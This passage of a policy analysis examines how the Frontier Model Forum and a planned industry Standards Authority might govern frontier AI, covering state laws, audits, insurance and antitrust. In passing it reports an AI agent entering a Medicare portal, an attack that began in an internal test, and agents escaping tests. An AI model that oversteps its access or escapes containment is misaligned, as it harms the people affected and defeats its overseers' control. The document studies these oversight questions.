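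The companies first wanted a body under federal oversight, but changed their plan after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The authority would keep the government out for now, but given the companies' original plan, it is not simply an attempt to do so.

All three companies already belong to the Forum, so they could have asked it to do this work. They may have wanted a body with more power than the Forum has, or one that did not need the agreement of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Either explanation would suggest a weakness in the Forum, though it could still give the new authority technical guidance.

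Critics doubt that any voluntary body is enough. The consumer group Public Citizen said the Hugging Face attack should end the "illusion" that industry initiatives can replace government oversight. Within the industry, the Open Security AI Alliance argued that the attack proved the leading developers could not be trusted to secure sensitive systems, according to *Tech giants link hands to praise open AI models*.

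### Laws that use the companies' own promises

American states have gone further than the federal government. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Several bills in Congress would add national requirements, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*.

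The Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Such audits can reward vague promises. Suppose one company promises to review the records of its agent tests every day and does so on 330 days of the year. Another promises to review them "regularly" and does so once a month. The auditor would find that the first company broke its promise on 35 days, but would have difficulty faulting the second.

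A federal draft published in June would avoid this problem by making auditors judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. A government agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would license the auditors. The draft's most controversial part would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

The Forum could gain influence from the state laws without any new powers. Companies that have to publish a safety framework can turn to the Forum's brief on what to put in one. If most companies copied the Forum's wording, auditors in Illinois would in effect be checking compliance with a text that the developers wrote together. There is no evidence yet that this is happening.

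British officials are also inclined to write standards with the industry. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, offered to help developers establish good practice that could later become formal standards, and said the institute did not want to impose requirements. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was less satisfied with voluntary arrangements. In November its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed measures missing from British law, including independent checks of safety claims, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop dangerous activity.

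Australia has announced the firmest response. Its government called OpenAI's disclosure of the Medicare incident inadequate. On 10 November it said it would legislate to require security controls, independent evaluations and rapid incident reports, with a new regulator and significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet published a draft law or a start date.

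The Australian announcement does not limit how officials may use what a company discloses in an incident report. The Forum had argued in May that companies share less when they fear penalties, and a government review of the Medicare incident recommended considering protections for companies that report. If Australia passes the law without such protections, researchers could compare how many near misses companies disclose there with how many they disclose in countries that offer them.

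## What the earlier cases imply for AI safety bodies

AI companies have had their own safety body only since 2023, so expectations about its future must be based largely on what happened in other industries. These comparisons work only if the AI body shares the features that produced the outcome elsewhere. API's Center for Offshore Safety, for example, gained power over auditors because American regulations required oil companies to use auditors it had accredited. An AI body that copied the Center's charter and fees would gain no such power without a similar rule.

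### Six conditions

The table compares the Frontier Model Forum with five of the earlier bodies on six conditions that affected how they fared. "Power to exclude" means the body or its private allies can shut a firm out of the business. The last column covers public authorities that can enforce rules without the body's help. A blank cell means the information is unknown.

| Body | Separate from lobbying | Power to exclude | Cost of leaving | One member's failure hurts others | Exposure to antitrust law | Public authority able to act alone |
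|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Says it does not lobby, but its members do | None published | Low | Yes | Low for sharing threats, higher for slowing development | In part, under state laws |
| ISDA | No | Large dealers can refuse other terms | High | Yes | | Yes, within each country |
| Center for Offshore Safety | No | Over audit firms only | Low, but audits remain compulsory | Yes | | Yes |
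| INPO (nuclear operators) | | None, but it can alert the regulator | | Yes | | Yes |
| CA/Browser Forum | | Yes, through browser makers | Low, but browser makers' rules still apply | Yes | | In part |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | | None | Low | | High | No authority set targets in its place |

The Frontier Model Forum has as little control over its members as the banks' alliance had. As with INPO, an accident at one member company can hurt all the others. After an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal, for example, Australia announced rules for the whole industry.

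A crisis that hurts a whole industry is not enough to make its standard-setting body effective. Chemical companies all suffered after Bhopal, yet Responsible Care did not reduce its members' pollution. INPO, the Center for Offshore Safety and the CA/Browser Forum could rely on an outside party that was able to stop a firm from doing business, but the Frontier Model Forum has no such partner. Only one of the six bodies has closed, so comparing them cannot show which conditions keep a body open.

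### Few developers, fast changes and foreign rivals

Six companies can watch one another closely, as nuclear operators do, but a group that small finds it hard to punish a member. If the Forum expelled one, it would lose a sixth of its membership, and the expelled company could keep selling its models.

The Frontier Model Forum could admit more members, because it defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company some months behind the leaders could therefore qualify. With more members, expelling one would harm the Forum less, but reaching agreement would take longer.

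AI models change much faster than oil platforms. Offshore operators have an audit every three years, while OpenAI was safety-testing a newer model within two months of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

Developers can also make a model more capable without further training by letting it make repeated attempts at a problem, reason for longer or use outside tools (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). A capability that takes 10²⁶ training calculations in one design may take only 10²⁴ in another that does more computing when it answers. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, so the second design would fall below the threshold.

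All six members of the Forum are American companies. Telecommunications bodies held together despite the dispute over Huawei, partly because splitting the standards would have hurt all their members. American and Chinese AI models do not have to work together in the same way, so developers lose less by following different rules. Any member can also object that a costly rule would help foreign competitors.

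Technical controls would not remove that objection. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

AI also lacks an established common standard like ISDA's contracts, so a developer that ignored the Forum's guidance would not be left without trading partners. The Forum wants its draft jailbreak ratings to become a standard across companies, but Ferreira reports that the Forum advises against relying on them yet. Companies that aren't locked into a standard can easily replace a bad rule, but they can also easily abandon the body that wrote it.

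### Expertise and conflicts of interest

The case for industry rule-making starts with developers' expertise. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging whether a company's precautions are adequate, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

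Funding also matters for AI safety bodies. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that he wanted most of its funding to come from industry, so that it could attract first-rate engineers and afford the computing power for large tests.

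Private bodies can also act faster than regulators. Mozilla dropped DigiNotar within days, while BSEE has still not evaluated API's 2019 edition of RP 75. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that rules prescribing every AI safeguard could soon be obsolete. People who build models may notice dangers that an official would miss, as INPO's reviewers can.

Experts can use their knowledge to protect themselves. The bankers who ran LIBOR understood it better than their critics, yet they left it almost unchanged in 2008. API's expertise did not stop it from writing weak safety standards. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

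AI companies have a similar conflict of interest. A company that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to one that does not. This gives AI companies a strong reason to understate the danger, and they employ the people who know most about it.

Smaller companies worry that the rules will be too strict for them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them. A standard can keep out small companies without making anyone safer, for instance if it required $20 million of paperwork a year but did not require a check on whether an agent could escape from a test.

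Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them draft rules, but a weaker reason to let them make the final decision. After Enron, the new American audit regulator kept the profession's standards but took control of them. Requiring a public agency to approve rules causes delay, which the agency could limit by letting the industry's updates take effect after 60 days unless it objected. It would still need staff who could recognise a bad update, and Frazier's argument gives reason to doubt that governments have enough such staff.

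### How independent audits would work

Outside auditors could supply some of that expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would also compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

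An audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. It would examine the whole company, including models used only internally. An audit limited to public products could have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more confidential material and rely less on what the company tells them. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, so the reliability of a clean report at the lower levels would still depend partly on the company's honesty.

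Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire when the facts behind them change. Suppose an auditor confirms on 1 March that a company's test machines cannot reach the internet, and on 20 March an engineer connects a new server to them. The finding would lapse at once, whereas a yearly certificate would remain valid for another 11 months. Because someone has to notice the new server, they also want continuous automatic monitoring.

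Such audits would need many more qualified auditors and stronger reasons for companies to accept them, such as governments requiring an audit before they buy a model. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that regulates American financial auditors. The government would approve its standards. Unlike the accounting profession's old Public Oversight Board, the new body could punish auditors, for example by withdrawing their accreditation.

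The most common objection is that the companies pay the auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditing, has pointed out this conflict of interest. Auditors may also have ties to the companies that don't involve payment. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, questions its independence because a co-founder of one of its funders now works at Anthropic.

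Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. They also want standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. By contrast, Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the White House accord for letting companies pick auditors who need no government licence, arguing that licensing can make regulation rigid.

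The Cato Institute expects the Federal Trade Commission to be able to punish companies that break their public promises. That would deter some false claims. But the accord's signatories did not specify what auditors must test, so a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor who tested very little.

Audits could also become a formality, as has already happened with offshore audits, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from the proposal. They have the experience to design audits, but less reason to ask whether the money would be better spent on government inspectors.

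### What insurers could add

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has more reason than an auditor to care whether a company is actually safe. Trout, who works in AI insurance and contributed to the auditing paper, argues that insurance could make AI developers more careful if lawmakers designed it well.

His argument begins with companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion accident. A court could take at most $50 billion, so the owners have little financial reason to worry about the other $150 billion.

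If the law required the developer to buy another $100 billion of cover, an insurer would have reason to worry about that part of the damage. Like a nuclear insurer, it could charge less if the developer took precautions, such as isolating its test machines. The public would still bear the remaining $50 billion of damage, and an insurer that could not pay such a claim would have less reason to care how large it was.

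Insurers can also inspect companies, refuse to cover dangerous ones and pay for safety research. Trout thinks these tools would be most useful in AI because developers are racing for customers, tend to be overconfident, and would all suffer from an accident like Three Mile Island.

Critics of the general idea cite insurers that did little to reduce risk. Some charged too little because they were competing for customers. Others encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

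Trout proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. It would cover a few large developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. With no competitor, it would have no reason to underprice the risk to win business. In a mutual with five equal members, a $10 billion claim by one member would cost each $2 billion, so members would have good reason to inspect one another beforehand. But they could also agree to go easy on one another, as peer reviewers sometimes do.

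He does not expect such an insurer to appear without a legal requirement. The law would also have to stop each developer from setting up an insurer solely to cover itself, since the developer would still carry its own risk. He prefers liability rules that make one party responsible for an accident, or that do not require victims to prove fault.

The hardest objection is that insurers have no records of AI catastrophes to base prices on, whereas car insurers have records of millions of accidents. Trout looks at how insurers have priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, where records are also thin. Even if such comparisons help, an insurer could set a premium too low for years before an accident exposed the mistake.

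Trout also considers whether insurance would crowd out safety rules and give insurers too much political influence. Lawmakers might put off writing rules because they think insurers are handling the problem. Insurers might lobby for stricter safety laws or for limits on what they have to pay.

### If the Forum remains an information-sharing club

The Frontier Model Forum could continue much as it is, with members exchanging warnings and nobody checking how they use those warnings. This is most likely if governments set the binding rules elsewhere and antitrust law continues to favour narrow cooperation.

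American officials said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. That guidance does not settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see an agreement to slow down as a restriction of output. AI companies therefore take much less legal risk by telling one another about a flaw than by agreeing to delay their models until everyone has fixed it.

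The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged jailbreak collections, improved safety procedures and reports of security flaws. The Forum has also used this material to prepare advice on prompts that could help with either legitimate research or an attack. It plans to try sharing information with non-member developers.

The Institute of International Finance is the closest precedent, because banks founded it to pool information and it has lasted more than 40 years. But the banks risked little by sharing information about governments that owed them money, such as Mexico's shortage of dollars. AI developers have to reveal their own faults, and a developer that admits its agents escaped may lose customers.

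The Institute also lost members once the IMF released more data. The Forum could similarly become less useful if governments or the planned Standards Authority circulated the same warnings.

One test will be whether members keep funding the Forum. If each member's minimum three-year commitment began when it joined, the founders' commitments ended in July 2026, and Amazon's and Meta's will end in May 2027. This path would look less likely if several members left after those dates, or if the Forum started checking members' conduct. Even if everyone stays, researchers would still need evidence that companies had fixed flaws because of one another's warnings.

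### If an industry body gains a role in public audits

A government could require audits and rely on an industry body to decide who is qualified to carry them out. The Center for Offshore Safety gained its role this way.

The planned Standards Authority is better placed to follow that route than the Frontier Model Forum, because its founders want it to certify auditors. California has already begun to write the public rules. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reports. He also asked experts to advise by November on whether evaluators should work permanently inside the leading companies and what counts as an adequate audit.

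The comparison between offshore drilling and AI is weakest when it comes to existing standards. After Deepwater Horizon, the government had a complete API standard that it could make compulsory within months. No AI standard is as complete or as widely accepted, so after an AI crisis officials would have to choose among drafts while the technology changed. They might then rely even more heavily on the industry, or write the rules themselves.

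Washington's plans have also been hard to predict. In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). That month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA. By late September the companies were planning one without government oversight. Even if Congress later gave such a body legal powers, courts would probably have to decide whether the Constitution allowed it, the question Frazier's paper examines.

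This path would look much less likely if governments licensed auditors themselves, as the June federal draft proposed, and less likely if they gave the work to a body that developers neither ran nor funded. A law requiring audits would not be enough to confirm this path, because the industry body might have no part in them.

### If members leave

A political or legal attack could make membership more trouble than it is worth, as it did for the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. This risk would be greatest if the Frontier Model Forum or the Standards Authority moved from sharing warnings to coordinating delays. AI companies have already asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow development together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

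Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for companies to cooperate on safety and invited them to discuss their concerns with him. Companies can also ask the department to review a specific plan in advance. Mondaq reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said genuine safety work needs no exemption.

Officials have not settled how antitrust law should treat agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the law should treat such agreements as ordinary safety cooperation or give them special protection. Private companies can also sue, regardless of what officials think. GARM closed within days of X's lawsuit, long before a judge dismissed the case.

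AI developers have less to gain by leaving a safety body than the banks had by leaving their climate alliance. A bank that left escaped a political attack and gave up a voluntary commitment. An AI developer that left would still have to obey state safety laws and suffer the effects if a competitor's model caused a disaster. Officials attacked the banks for doing too much about climate change, but many of those pressing AI companies want stricter safety measures, so leaving could make a developer look reckless.

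A serious antitrust investigation would test whether the banks' alliance is a good guide to AI. The alliance would be a poor guide if officials demanded documents about the AI companies' cooperation and every member stayed without weakening the rules.

The Forum could also lose importance while keeping all its members. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI might keep paying their fees but send their best engineers to the Standards Authority, much as European countries stayed in ISO while moving staff and money to European standards. Researchers couldn't detect this from the membership list, so they would need to know who attends the Forum's technical meetings and how often members still send it warnings.
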